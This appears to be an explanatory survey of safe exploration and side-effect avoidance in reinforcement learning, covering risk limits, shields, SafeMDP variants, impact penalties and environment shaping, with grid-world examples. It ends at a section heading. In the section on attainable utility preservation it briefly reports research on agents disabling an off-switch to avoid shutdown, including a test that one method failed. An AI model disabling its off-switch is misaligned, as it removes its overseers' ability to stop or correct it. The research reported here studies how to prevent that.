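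A 5% limit allows the route if it applies to each move and forbids it if it applies to the run.

The expected number of unsafe entries (0.10) is slightly higher than the probability of any harm (0.0975) because both cells might be unsafe. That case has a probability of 0.0025 and counts once towards the probability of harm but twice towards the expected number, since a robot that survives column 2 goes on to enter column 4. The two figures are equal if the first unsafe entry ends the run, as in the model of Mazumdar and colleagues.

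The gap between the expected number of unsafe entries and the probability of at least one is wider on longer routes. If a route crosses twenty such cells and their safety is independent, the expected number is 1, but the probability of at least one unsafe entry is 64%. The gap also depends on whether the cells' safety is correlated. Suppose the owner sowed either both patches or neither, so that both cells are unsafe with probability 0.05 and otherwise both are safe. The expected number of unsafe entries is still 0.10, but the probability of at least one falls to 0.05. The straight route now meets a 5% limit on the probability of an unsafe entry per run, but still exceeds a budget of 0.05 expected unsafe entries.

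### How risk adds up

A robot that takes an independent 1% risk of failure at each of 100 steps has a probability of 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37, of finishing without a failure, and so about a 63% chance of at least one. To keep the total risk at 5%, it would have to limit the risk at each step to about 0.05%.

Mazumdar and colleagues point out that if nothing ends the run, a robot that faces the same risk at every step, however small, will eventually fail with probability 1. The total risk stays low only if the risk per step shrinks fast enough. For example, if the first step carries a 1% risk and each later step carries half the risk of the one before, the total never exceeds 2%.

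However, repeating a risky trip does not always add risk. On the ice grid, each crossing carries a separate 1% chance of ending in the pit, so a robot that crosses every day for 100 days has the same 63% chance of ending up there. In the two-route grid, each cell is either safe or unsafe from the start, and the robot doesn't know which. Once it has crossed unharmed, it can use that route any number of times without further risk, as long as the cells don't change. Before the first crossing, its chance of ever meeting an unsafe cell on that route is therefore 9.75%, however many trips it plans to make.

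The guarantees in the research differ in how much they cover.

| What the limit applies to | Examples |
|---|---|
| One action | Shields with a threshold, including that of Brorholt and colleagues |
| One plan or iteration | Moldovan and Abbeel's return level; SafeMDP as tested on Mars |
| One whole run | SafeMDP's theorem; the shields of Heck and colleagues and of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues |
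| The average over runs | Constrained MDPs |

Brorholt and colleagues' shield does not count the risk the agent has already taken, which keeps the calculation manageable. With a 5% threshold, such a shield would let the robot into column 4 regardless of what it had risked in column 2. Turchetta and colleagues say they switched to a limit per iteration because each step beyond known ground uses up part of a "probability budget", so a limit on the whole run makes the robot very cautious.

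Even a limit on the risk of a whole run applies to each run separately, so the risk adds up over repeated runs. A robot with a 1% risk of failure each day has a 97% chance of failing at least once within a year. An owner who needs the robot to last has to limit the risk over its whole working life.

A guarantee may also cover only the finished policy and not the learning period, which is no help to a rover that has to learn on Mars. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) lists algorithms by the kind of limit they use. Only one of those that learn by acting under a limit on average total cost guarantees safety during training, compared with seven of the eight with a fixed limit at every step. Later work, such as that of Zuo and Stradi, has added average-cost methods that stay within the limit from the first episode.

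### Converting one standard into another

Wachi and colleagues compare seven ways of writing a safety constraint. They call a conversion from one constraint to another exact if both permit the same policies. Under a conservative conversion, every policy that meets the new constraint also meets the original, but the new constraint may forbid some policies that the original permits.

A limit on visits to unsafe cells is equivalent to a cost budget in which each visit costs 1. A limit on the total harm in every run is equivalent to a limit on the harm at each step, provided the agent keeps track of how much more harm it is allowed to do. If a mower may do at most three units of damage per run and has already done two, its next action may do at most one.

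An average budget is harder to convert into limits on each step. Wachi and colleagues do this using the expected remaining budget at each step, which depends on the policy. Limits fixed in advance would be stricter than the budget. If a designer split a budget of 0.10 into 0.05 for each of two steps, the robot could not take a route with a single 8% risk, even though its total risk is within the budget.

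Replacing a limit on the probability of any unsafe entry with an equal limit on the expected number of unsafe entries is conservative, because the probability can't exceed the expected number. A limit on the probability also limits the expected number if there is a maximum number of unsafe entries per run. If that maximum is *K*, the expected number is at most *K* times the probability of any unsafe entry. In the two-route grid *K* is 2, so a 5% limit on the probability guarantees only that the expected number is at most 0.10.

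Chen, Subramanian and Paternain (2023), in *Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, put a bound on the reward that this conservative conversion can cost. The loss is at most

λδ*T*/(*T* + 1),

where δ is the permitted risk, *T* + 1 is the number of time steps in a run, and λ is the reward the agent could gain per unit of extra harm, with harm measured as the share of the run spent in unsafe cells. For the two-route grid with a 5% limit and runs as long as the detour, λ is 360 and the bound is 16 moves. The actual loss is only about 0.05 moves, because the average limit lets the robot go straight in 50% of runs and the probability limit in 51%. So the bound can be far too pessimistic, and on a short route with few hazards the choice between the two limits may hardly matter.

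Discounting can undo the protection. If later costs count for less, an unsafe step near the end of a run uses up little of the budget. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* shows that the risk can then exceed the intended limit by a factor of up to

κ = (1 + γ⁻¹ + γ⁻² + … + γ⁻ᵀ)/(*T* + 1),

where γ is the discount factor. With γ = 0.99, an intended limit of 5% becomes 8.6% over 100 steps. Over 500 steps the bound is above 100%, so it guarantees nothing. Dividing the budget by κ restores the original limit but makes the robot more cautious.

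Designers accept these complications because average limits are easier to work with. The same paper's humanoid robot and drone were trained under an average limit because learning tended to stall when the limit applied directly to the probability of a failed run, probably because a single pass or fail per run gives a learner little information. A limit on average cost also fits into a linear program, while a limit on the probability that a run's total cost is too high generally does not.

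That difficulty concerns computation more than data. Lu and Yi (2026), in *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates*, add the remaining budget to the agent's state, so that a computer can work out the probability of overspending step by step, backwards from the end. They prove that the number of samples needed grows as

*SA*[1/((1 − γ)³ε²) + 1/((1 − γ)ρ²)],

leaving out logarithms, where *S* and *A* are the numbers of states and actions, ε is the acceptable loss of reward and ρ is a safety margin. The second term is the price of the probability limit. With γ = 0.9 and both ε and ρ at 0.1, it is a hundredth of the first, which an agent has to pay even without a safety limit. The result assumes that each action has only a few possible outcomes and that some solver can handle the planning problem, which may itself be very slow.

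The standards agree completely only when the limit is zero. If no step carries any risk, no run does either, and the average harm is zero, so a shield that checks one action at a time protects the whole run. Heck and colleagues' impossibility proof applies to every limit strictly between 0 and 1.

### What one risky crossing buys

A robot that never enters an unknown cell takes four extra moves on every trip. If the cells don't change, a robot that crosses them successfully once can keep using the shorter route. Over 1,000 trips, including the first, it saves 4,000 moves and faces the 9.75% risk only on the first crossing.

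Suppose that an unsafe cell wrecks the robot, that replacing it counts as 1,000 moves, and that the replacement takes the detour. Over *N* trips, trying the straight route saves an average of 0.9025 × 4*N* = 3.61*N* moves. The average loss from a wreck is 0.0975 × 1,000 = 97.5 moves, ignoring the few moves made before it. The saving is larger than the loss if *N* is at least 28.

If a robot cannot be replaced, a wreck also loses every later trip. Having more trips ahead therefore increases the possible loss and the possible saving from the straight route in the same proportion, so the number of trips does not affect which route is better. Let each completed trip be worth *v* moves. The detour then earns *v* − 8 per trip, and the straight route earns 0.9025(*v* − 4) on average, so the straight route is better only if *v* is below about 45. If a trip is worth 100 moves, the detour earns 92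 and the straight route about 87.

The crossing is easier to justify for a fleet. If 100 robots share a map, their operator can send one ahead. The possible loss is still one robot, but a success shortens the trips of all 100, so the crossing is worth the risk unless a trip is worth more than about 3,700 moves. If all 100 set out together over the same two cells, there is a 9.75% chance of losing the whole fleet. If each robot explores different ground with the same odds, the operator will probably lose about ten of them.

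These sums also apply only if the same person saves the moves and bears the harm. A neighbour whose seedlings are in column 2 gains nothing from a shorter route, so no number of later trips makes the risk worthwhile for the neighbour.

### Which facts would settle the dispute

Chen and colleagues object to average limits because they can permit some harm in every run. A mower limited to an average of three ruts a day may make three ruts every day. A defender of averages can reply that the owner agreed to this, and that the cost of repair depends on the season's total. The reply is convincing if the harm is repairable, there are many runs, and no single run can do ruinous damage. It fails for Chen and colleagues' example of a self-driving car, because many safe trips do not make up for hitting a pedestrian.

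Under a limit on the probability of any harm, a run with one rut counts the same as a run with fifty. That doesn't matter if the first unsafe cell ends the run, but it is too crude for a lawn. Lu and Yi's kind of limit is a good alternative because it restricts the probability that total harm exceeds a chosen amount. An owner could accept one rut per run and still keep the chance of ten very low. Somebody still has to choose the amount of harm, the probability limit, and the period they apply to.

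Wachi and colleagues note that requiring certainty usually brings more safety and less reward. The argument for accepting less reward is that if every step has zero risk, the total risk stays zero however long the robot works, and nobody has to trust an estimate such as 0.95. This argument is persuasive when harm is permanent, there is only one robot, and the safe detour adds four moves, but it is much weaker when there is no detour.

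Certainty that a route is safe also depends on the map being correct. Suppose each cell marked "safe" had a 1.5% chance of being marked wrongly, independently of the others. The seven cells between the start and the goal on the detour would then have a combined risk of about 10%, close to that of the straight route, which would rise to about 11% because column 3 might be marked wrongly too.

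## When crossing a cell changes it

A robot may change the cells it crosses, so a map of safe cells can be correct when the robot sets out and wrong by the time it turns back. SafeMDP and most methods based on it assume that crossing a cell never changes it, while Zhang and colleagues assume that every crossing of a carpet leaves it dirty. Whether a crossing changes a cell matters to the owner of the ground and to a robot that needs the same cell again.

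### Four cases

Two facts decide whether the owner can object to a crossing: whether it changes the cell, and whether the owner allows the change.

| | Change allowed | Change forbidden |
|---|---|---|
| Crossing changes the cell | acceptable | not acceptable |
| Crossing leaves the cell as it was | acceptable | acceptable |

Changing a cell by crossing it makes the route unsafe only if the change is forbidden, although the cell may still be dangerous to the robot. A robot that learns that its wheels leave no mark on a patch can therefore cross it without asking anyone.

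Suppose that crossing changes a cell with probability *q* and that the owner allows the change with probability *p*, independently of whether it happens. The crossing is then acceptable with probability

1 − *q*(1 − *p*).

Let *q* be 0.5 and *p* be 0.6 for both unknown cells in the two-route grid. Each crossing is acceptable with probability 0.8, so the straight route is acceptable with probability 0.64 if the cells are independent. The route's probability rises to 1 if the robot finds out that neither cell changes, and falls to 0.6 if it finds out that only one does, or to 0.36 if both do.

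Checking the ground lets the robot ask fewer questions and use the route more often, but it doesn't make the route acceptable more often, since these figures still average 0.64. A robot that doesn't check has to treat both cells as though they change. It asks about column 2, then about column 4 if the first answer is yes, so it asks 1.6 questions on average and can use the route in 36% of cases. A robot that checks first asks only about cells that change, so it asks 0.9 questions on average and can use the route in 64% of cases.

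The robot might check by driving over similar soil where ruts are allowed and looking back. If both patches have the same soil, so that either both change or neither does, one look is enough to tell whether they change. The straight route is then acceptable with probability 0.68.

For Zhang and colleagues' carpets, *q* is 1, and only *p* is left to find out.

### Cells that give way

A change can also matter to the robot when no owner minds it. Suppose each safe unknown cell in the two-route grid is a thin crust that bears the robot once and then collapses. After crossing column 2, the robot can't go back that way. If it sees from column 3 that column 4 is unsafe, which has a probability of 0.05, it is stuck in column 3, whereas it could have turned back on a map that never changed.

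SafeMDP's return condition would not prevent this, because it requires a path home through cleared cells, and column 2 would count as cleared. SafeMDP also never lowers its lower bound for a cell, so a cell that collapses stays in the safe set. To avoid the mistake, the robot has to plan the way out and the way home together, so that it crosses no crust twice.

If crossing a cell changes it, one safe crossing is no longer evidence that the next will be safe. When a cell's crust wears out gradually, for example, each safe crossing shows that the crust was strong enough that time but also weakens it.

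This removes most of the reward for taking the risk. On fixed ground, a robot that counts a wreck as a loss of 1,000 moves is better off trying the straight route if it has at least 28 trips to make, because one success shortens all of them. If the crusts bear only one crossing, a success saves four moves in total, while the expected loss from a wreck is still 97.5. Sending one robot ahead doesn't help a fleet of 100 either, because the scout would destroy the route for the other 99.

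### What the state has to record

When crossings change cells, where the robot can go next depends on what it has already crossed, so the state has to record that too. Each cell that can be in two conditions doubles the number of states. A six-by-six grid with 14 carpets, each clean or dirty, can have

36 × 2¹⁴ = 589,824

states. If each of the 14 cells could be intact, weakened or broken, there would be about 172 million. A ten-by-ten grid with 40 carpets has up to 110 trillion.

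A robot can often do without most of this record. If it must not dirty a carpet, it can delete that cell from its map, and if it may, it can ignore the dirt, which doesn't affect where it can go afterwards. Either way, the 36 positions are enough. The robot needs the record when a cell's condition affects later moves, as with a crust, or when permission depends on what the robot has already done. Even then, a short record is sometimes enough. If the owner allows at most five carpet crossings in total, the robot only needs to add a counter from 0 to 5, which makes 216 states.

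### Changes that can be undone

A robot can undo some changes, such as opening a door, but not others, such as dirtying a carpet by driving over it. Zhang and colleagues call a feature "revertible" if the robot may change it but must restore its initial value by the end of the episode. Planning with revertible features also requires keeping track of time.

The robot can therefore ask two questions about the same door: whether it may open the door, and whether it may leave it open. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, a robot using a greedy method and limited to a two-part question asked both of these about door 2. With their minimax-regret method, the robot instead asked whether it could open door 2 and whether it could dirty the carpet. Closing the door takes only one extra step, so permission to leave it open is worth much less than permission to dirty the carpet.

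If the robot has too many such conditions to consider, it can treat a feature as revertible even when the owner would sometimes let the change stand. The robot then takes a few extra steps but breaks no rule.

Restoring a feature doesn't always undo the effects of changing it. Zhang and colleagues mention that an open door may let the cat out, and closing it won't bring the cat back. A robot that treats doors as revertible when it plans therefore needs to include the cat in its model too.

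### Ground that changes by itself

Zhang and colleagues assume that nothing changes unless the robot changes it. *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes with Time-Variant Safety* (Wachi, Kajino and Munawar, 2018) studies cells whose safety changes with time, whether or not the robot visits them. Its main example is a solar-powered rover near one of the moon's poles, where a cell is safe only while it has enough light.

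Their algorithm, ST-SafeMDP, extends SafeMDP by adding time to the Gaussian process, so recent measurements count for more than old ones. It also assumes a limit *L*ₜ on how fast a cell's safety can change, in addition to the limit *L*ₛ on how much it can differ between neighbouring cells. A measurement can then clear a cell *d* steps away, *k* time steps later, only if

*l* − *L*ₛ*d* − *L*ₜ*k* ≥ *h*,

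where *l* is the lower bound at the measured cell and *h* is the threshold.

The earlier example had a lower bound of 0.9, a threshold of 0.5 and an *L*ₛ of 0.3 per cell. If *L*ₜ is 0.05 per time step, the measured cell stays cleared for eight steps and its neighbour for only two. Once a cell is no longer cleared, the robot needs a new measurement.

The safe set can therefore shrink, which changes the return condition. The cells the robot came from may be dark by the time it gets back, so it needs a move to a cell that will be safe at the next step. This makes the definition circular, because whether a cell is in the current safe set depends on the safe set one step later. Wachi and colleagues replace the future set with a smaller one that they can calculate now, made up of cells whose safety would stay above the threshold even if it fell as fast as *L*ₜ allows.

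If the assumptions hold and the robot always has a cell in its safe set to move to, it enters only safe cells with probability at least 1 − δ. As in the Mars test of SafeMDP, the experiments used a confidence factor of 2 instead of the much larger one in the theorem.

Wachi and colleagues ran 100 simulations on random 20-by-20 grids and one on a square kilometre near the lunar south pole. For the lunar simulation, they interpolated between five real images to get 200 time steps covering about 15 days.

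| Method | Random grids: runs with a failure | Random grids: share of safe cells found | Moon: unsafe actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ST-SafeMDP | 0 of 100 | 43% | 0 |
| Ignores time | 36 of 100 | 28% | 17 |
| Models time and place separately | 25 of 100 | 36% | 14 |
| Random moves | 100 of 100 | not reported | 47 |
| Seeks information, ignores safety | 100 of 100 | not reported | 55 |

The difference between 0 and 36 failures is large enough to show that a robot shouldn't treat a drifting map as fixed. The method that ignored time didn't explore any faster, and on these grids, 22% of the cells it classified as safe were unsafe, compared with none for ST-SafeMDP. The moon result is weaker evidence because it comes from one site. Interpolating between images also makes the light fade gradually, as the method assumes, whereas the edge of a real shadow can cross a cell quickly.

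ST-SafeMDP doesn't solve the problem of a crust that suddenly collapses under the robot's wheels. Its safety values depend on time and place but not on what the robot has done, and Wachi and colleagues exclude hazards that appear suddenly between one step and the next.

### Harm that depends on earlier steps

Some harm comes from a series of steps that would be harmless one at a time. In *Safe MDP Planning by Learning Temporal Patterns of Undesirable Trajectories*, Low, Kumar and Sanner (2023) give the example of a dirty zone between an agent and its goal. One time step in the zone does no harm, two or three do mild harm, and four or more do severe harm. In their second example, a server room can be above 21 °C for two time steps without harm if a cooler step separates them, but not if they are consecutive.

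A fixed cost per step can't describe a zone where one step does no harm but ten steps do. The cost of a harmless step must be zero, so the total for ten steps would also be zero. A designer could add a counter to the state, but Low and colleagues object that this makes the agent's main task harder to solve, and that nobody may know in advance which counts matter.

Their method learns the pattern from examples. People label complete runs as harmless, mildly harmful or severely harmful, and a neural network learns to predict the label from the sequence of states and actions. The agent then uses a Lagrangian method to maximise its reward while keeping the predicted share of harmful runs below a limit.

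It is hard to tell which step in a harmful run caused the harm. A simple version of the method makes every action in the run less likely. The main version uses the network and a model of the environment to calculate how each action affected the predicted harm, and adjusts mostly the actions that affected it most.

Low and colleagues compared both versions with an earlier method that learns a penalty for each step, using two grid worlds. In the first, the agent had to push a box without crossing carpet or fragile flooring. In the second, it had to drive without speeding past pedestrians or through puddles. Mild harm adds 5 to the harm score, and severe harm adds 10.

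| Method | Box: reward | Box: harm | Driving: reward | Driving: harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier method | −30.43 | 0.76 | −26.59 | 8.24 |
| Simple version | −28.29 | 59.00 | −28.10 | 5.10 |
| Main version | −26.80 | 0.30 | −25.78 | 2.97 |

The simple version did badly with the box because the method penalized the whole run, even though pushing the box causes harm only on certain floors. The driving results are less clear because the harm scores varied more between runs than between methods.

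Each harmful step in these grid tests could be recognised on its own, so they don't test whether the method handles harm that builds up. The dirty zone test does, but it uses a continuous map. The agent had to avoid harm in at least 95% of runs there. The main version of the method almost always met this requirement, the simple version never did, and an agent trained only for reward did harm in nearly every run.

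The network for each of these tasks needed close to 200,000 labelled runs, including harmful ones. Low and colleagues collected the runs from agents that had no information about the harm. The method can therefore stop an agent from repeating known damage, but it gives no protection the first time the damage occurs.

### Preparing the ground beforehand

The owner can cover a rug so that nobody needs to ask whether the robot may dirty it. In terms of the four cases, this makes *q* zero, so *p* no longer matters. Covering one of the two patches in the earlier example would raise the probability that the straight route is acceptable from 0.64 to 0.8, and covering both would raise it to 1.

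Saisubramanian and Zilberstein (2021), in *Mitigating Negative Side Effects via Environment Shaping*, turn this into a procedure.

1. The robot plans for its task alone and shows the person some sample runs.
2. The person estimates the damage. If it is more than they will tolerate, they choose the modification with the largest reduction in damage, less its cost.
3. The robot plans again for the modified room. If it can no longer do its task well enough, the person undoes the modification.
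4. They repeat this until the damage is tolerable, or no remaining modification is worth its cost.

If someone puts a sheet over the rug, the robot doesn't need to know what a rug is. This is useful when the robot's model includes only its task, and also when the rug covers the whole floor and the robot is unlikely to get permission to cross it. The sheet doesn't change the robot's plan, so nobody has to retrain or retest the robot.

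The procedure depends on people being willing to do the work. Saisubramanian and Zilberstein surveyed people online about a household robot and a self-driving car, and analysed 180 valid responses for each.

| | Household robot | Self-driving car |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed modification | protective sheet | sensor that slows the car at potholes |
| Willing to install it | 74.45% | 92.5% |
| Of those, willing to buy it | 64.39% (at $10) | 62.04% (at $50) |

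Most respondents also said they would put up with minor damage. About 77% would tolerate a cleaning robot that sprayed water on the wall. They were judging imagined robots and didn't have to install or pay for anything, so their answers are better evidence that people find the idea acceptable than of what owners would do.

In a simulation, a robot had to push a box across a 15-by-15 grid containing a rug and a vase, and a simulated person could choose among 24 modifications. After seeing at most five sample runs, the person found a modification that prevented damage. A robot that only avoided the specific actions a person had disapproved of did no better than one that received no feedback, because it replaced them with other actions that could be just as bad.

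Shaping also scales well with the number of robots. In a second simulation, with 10 to 300 vehicles, one modified road helped every vehicle that used it, while individual feedback required someone to watch each vehicle. But Saisubramanian and Zilberstein limit the method to damage that isn't critical to safety. It also requires someone to get to the terrain before the robot does, which rules out using it on Mars.

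### Penalising side effects

When nobody can list the permitted changes or prepare the environment beforehand, the agent might use a general rule against disturbing things. Leike and colleagues built their box grid to test for such a rule. The agent gets 50 points for reaching the goal and loses one per step. A hidden score deducts another 5 points if the box ends up against a wall, or 10 if it is in a corner. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) gives the totals.

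| Route | Visible score | Hidden score |
|---|---|---|
| Push the box down into the corner | 45 | 35 |
| Take the longer way and push it to the right | 43 | 43 |

In 2017, Leike and colleagues trained two standard learning algorithms, A2C and Rainbow, for a million steps each. Both learned to get a high visible score regardless of whether anyone could move the box back.

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, add a penalty to the reward:

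*r* − β · *d*(current state, baseline state).

Here *d* measures how far the world is from a baseline, and β sets the weight of the penalty. Unlike a ban on irreversible changes, a penalty lets the agent make one, such as breaking eggs for an omelette, if the reward is large enough. The designer has to choose the baseline and the measure, and poor choices create new problems.

Using the starting state as the baseline penalizes the agent for changes it didn't cause. Krakovna and colleagues show this in a grid with a sushi restaurant, where a conveyor belt carries a dish to a hungry customer. The agent can reach its goal just as quickly without touching the dish, but under this baseline it takes the dish off the belt, because the starting state can't be reached once the customer eats the dish.

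The baseline can instead be the state the world would be in if the agent had never acted. This fixes the sushi problem but causes another. In a second grid, the agent earns a reward for taking a vase off a belt before the vase falls and breaks. Without the agent, the vase would have broken, so an intact vase counts as a deviation. The agent therefore collects its reward and then puts the vase back on the belt.

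A "stepwise" baseline compares each action with doing nothing at that step. The agent is penalized for each change only once, when it makes it, so it has no reason to reverse a rescue. But putting a vase on a belt does no damage until later, so the agent also has to predict what would happen if it did nothing from then on.

### Measuring how much a change matters

The simplest measure depends only on whether the agent can get back to the baseline. It fails in the box grid. An agent that pushes the box to the right can push it back, but then ends up on the other side of the box, so it can't restore the exact starting state. Both routes therefore get the maximum penalty, and the agent takes the shorter one. By this measure, breaking a hundred vases is also no worse than breaking one.

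Krakovna and colleagues instead propose relative reachability, which measures the average loss in the agent's ability to reach each possible state. Pushing the box into the corner makes every state with the box elsewhere unreachable, while pushing it to the right makes fewer states unreachable. The longer route therefore gets a smaller penalty. In their tests, an agent using this measure with the stepwise baseline avoided all three mistakes: disturbing the sushi, putting the vase back and ignoring the size of the damage.

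The measure still gives odd results when many cells can change. Suppose a robot can dirty 14 carpets in any combination and can't clean them. Dirtying one makes half of all states unreachable, so the penalty is 1/2 if the measure ignores how long it takes to reach a state. The second carpet makes half of the remaining states unreachable and adds 1/4, the third adds 1/8, and the sixth adds only 1/64. The total penalty for all 14 is less than twice the penalty for the first. The robot therefore has less reason to avoid each further carpet, which an owner who minds each carpet equally wouldn't want.

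The calculation is also slow. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020) points out that the work of estimating reachability between all pairs of states grows with the square of the number of states. The grid with 589,824 states has about 348 billion pairs.

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, measure the agent's ability to pursue other goals instead. The designer supplies some auxiliary reward functions, which can be random. The penalty for action *a* in state *s* is

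λ · Σ |*Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) − *Q*ᵢ(*s*, ∅)| / Σ *Q*ᵢ(*s*, ∅),

where *Q*ᵢ is the most the agent could go on to earn under auxiliary reward *i*, ∅ is doing nothing, and λ sets the weight. A box in a corner reduces what the agent could earn under any reward that favours a box elsewhere.

The penalty counts gains in ability as well as losses. Otherwise, an agent that expects to be switched off could disable its off-switch without penalty, because staying on increases the reward it can get.

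Turner and colleagues tested this on five small grids where the agent could trap a crate, bump into a person, disable an off-switch, put a rescued vase back on a belt or block a pallet. In the crate grid, five random auxiliary rewards were enough to keep the agent from trapping the crate. This suggests that quite different goals tend to depend on the same parts of the world.

The version that learned without a model failed the off-switch test. The agent is switched off unless it disables the switch within two steps, so it can do nothing at the first step and still disable the switch at the second. With a discount factor of 0.996 and an auxiliary reward of 1 per step for staying on, comparing disabling the switch with one step of doing nothing gives a penalty of only 1 before scaling, although the agent would lose 250 in auxiliary reward if it were switched off. Comparing outcomes over several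 steps of doing nothing corrects this.

Neither measure depends on what the owner wants. The robot is penalized for dirtying a carpet even if the owner doesn't mind, and it may receive almost no penalty for opening a door that the owner wanted closed, since it can close the door again. The penalties estimate how much a change could matter, and the robot can find out whether it does by asking the owner.

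### Later tests of penalties

Later work tried penalties on larger grids. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* found that a single auxiliary reward, which the agent learned without supervision, was enough to discourage side effects. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) describes such tests in SafeLife, a set of grids with living patterns that an agent can destroy. Researchers score the tests by comparing the green patterns at the end of a run with those that would have existed had the world been left undisturbed. In one example, an ordinary agent destroys fragile green cells on the way to its goal, while an agent with the penalty leaves them intact.

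The weight λ remains hard to set. Side effects return if it is too low, and in Turner and colleagues' grids the agent never finishes its task if it is above 1. Reaching the goal ends the episode, after which the agent can earn nothing under any auxiliary reward, so finishing is worth 1 − λ. Turner and colleagues suggest starting with a high weight and lowering it until the agent does something useful.

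*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) describes a method that adjusts the weight automatically while the agent works and guarantees a limit on the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes. This guarantee suits a mower that makes many small mistakes, but it is less help to the owner of a single vase, because the vase can break early even if the long-run rate is low.

Caution can also keep an agent from completing its task. *RLVP* (2026) trained agents with a penalty but no reward for the task, and success fell to zero in every run. The paper calls this the "inaction trap". Zhang and colleagues' linear program avoids this trap by requiring the robot to reach the goal.

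## What must be known before the first step

To judge whether an unknown cell is safe to enter for the first time, a robot needs information from elsewhere, such as a set of cells that somebody has checked, a belief about the terrain, practice in a simulator, or answers from a person. The five approaches rely on different sources, and they fail in different ways when the source is wrong.

### Two grids that look alike

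Suppose a robot starts in the middle of a corridor with a charging station at each end, and has to reach either one.

| | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Cell 4 | Cell 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid A | goal | safe | start | trap | goal |
| Grid B | goal | trap | start | safe | goal |

From its starting cell, the robot can't tell the two grids apart, and it learns nothing by waiting. Cell 2 is on the only safe path to a goal in Grid A but is a trap in Grid B. A robot that knew which grid it was in could reach a goal without risk.

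Whatever rule the robot follows, it first moves left with some probability *p*, first moves right with some probability *q*, and otherwise stays where it is forever. In Grid A, it reaches a goal with probability *p* and gets trapped with probability *q*. In Grid B, these probabilities are swapped. Its chance of success in each grid therefore equals its chance of getting trapped in the other. A rule that keeps the risk of getting trapped at or below 5% in both grids succeeds at most 5% of the time in either, and a rule with no such risk in either grid never succeeds.

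This is the "Heaven or Hell" problem in grid form. Plaut and colleagues list three ways around it: assuming that the agent can recover from every error, giving it prior knowledge, or letting it ask for help. If the robot correctly assigns Grid A a 99% probability, it can go left with a 1% risk. If it can ask somebody who knows the corridor, it needs to ask only one question.

### What each approach takes for granted

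| Approach | What it assumes at the start | What happens if this is false |
|---|---|---|
| Inference from neighbours | A safe starting set and a limit on how sharply safety changes between cells | The robot drives over a sudden edge after calculating that the next cell is safe |
| A likely way back | A correct belief about where moves may lead | The robot enters a trap because it overestimates its chance of return |
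| A harm budget | A signal that reports the cost of each action and, for safe learning, a policy already within the budget | The robot treats unreported harm as free, or exceeds the budget while learning |
| A shield | A map of possible moves, with their probabilities or enough data to estimate them | The shield permits moves towards hazards that its map leaves out |
| Asking a person | A truthful user and a model that predicts every side effect | The robot makes a change that the user wrongly allowed, or one it didn't foresee |

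The robot's initial belief can be inaccurate and still be useful, as long as it gives the true world a probability above zero. Two observations that are each ten times likelier in the true world than in the others raise a probability of 1% to about 50%, but no evidence can raise a probability of zero. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, add that updating a belief is often too slow to compute in a complex world. Considering only a short list of possible worlds makes the update fast enough, but the list may leave out the true world, which would give it a probability of zero.

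A designer who doubts an assumption can often replace it with a more cautious one, such as a higher limit on how sharply the ground may change. But a robot that starts out too cautious, like one with an overly strict shield, may never collect the data needed to justify less caution.

### How safe ground and knowledge limit each other

*On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (Yang, Zheng and Li, 2026) studies how far a robot can ever get by exploring safely. The robot's "uncertain model" lists every result the robot considers possible for each action in each state. The robot may take an action only if every listed result is safe and leaves it with a permitted next action. The permitted actions, together with the states where the robot may take them, make up its "feasible zone".

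A better model leaves fewer possible results to consider, so more actions qualify and the zone grows. A larger zone lets the robot try more actions, which improves the model. The SEE algorithm uses this loop.

1. It finds the largest feasible zone that the current model supports.
2. It tries the actions in that zone and replaces each list of possible results with the one that occurred. (The world contains no randomness, so one trial is enough.)
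3. It uses a Lipschitz constant to rule out results elsewhere, much as Bıyık and colleagues' jumping robot does.

The loop stops when neither the zone nor the model changes, a state Yang and colleagues call an equilibrium. They prove that the zone never shrinks and the model's uncertainty never increases. The final zone may still be smaller than the truly safe one, and more exploration won't enlarge it.

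The robot provably needs some assumption like continuity. Once its safe zone is as large as the model allows, it can expand the zone only by ruling out some possible results of actions outside it. All its data come from actions inside the zone, so without an assumption that relates those actions to the ones outside, the robot can never expand its first zone.

One test simulated a robot moving along a line, with whole-number positions from −20 to 20 and velocities from −15 to 15. The robot could change its velocity by up to 2 per step and had to keep its position and velocity within those ranges. Its starting model treated every result within 2 units of the true one as possible, except in a small area around position 0 and velocity 0, where the model was exact. The true Lipschitz constant was 1.73.

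| Change to the starting knowledge | Share of the truly safe zone found |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Possible results up to 10 units from the truth | 100% |
| Exact patch with a radius of 1 instead of 2 | 0.44% |
| Exact patch reduced to a single point | 0.04% |
| Lipschitz constant set at 1.90 | 100% |
| Lipschitz constant set at 2.00 | 1.08% |
| Lipschitz constant set at 2.50 | 0.84% |

With a much vaguer model, the robot needed only three more rounds, 11 instead of 8. But overestimating the Lipschitz constant by 16% made the robot so cautious about smoothness that exploration ended almost immediately.

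In a simulated pendulum test, however, a vaguer starting model did reduce how much the robot could explore. It found 52% of the safe zone with the standard settings, but only 10% when the error in the starting model rose from 3 units to 4. In a third test, a simulated unicycle that had to avoid an obstacle found 96% of the safe zone even without an exact patch.

SEE broke no safety limits in these tests. But the researchers built each starting model around the true one, so the tests don't show what happens when the robot starts with a false model. Yang and colleagues argue that a false model is safe to use if its worst case is at least as dangerous as reality. For example, if the model predicts that the robot will slide towards a pit, but the robot actually slides away from it, the error does no harm.

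One suggestion is to start with a high Lipschitz constant and lower it until the robot can explore, without going below the true value. Another is to estimate the constant statistically from recorded moves. Neither method reveals a cliff if all the data come from gently sloping ground.

### Terrain that was missing from training

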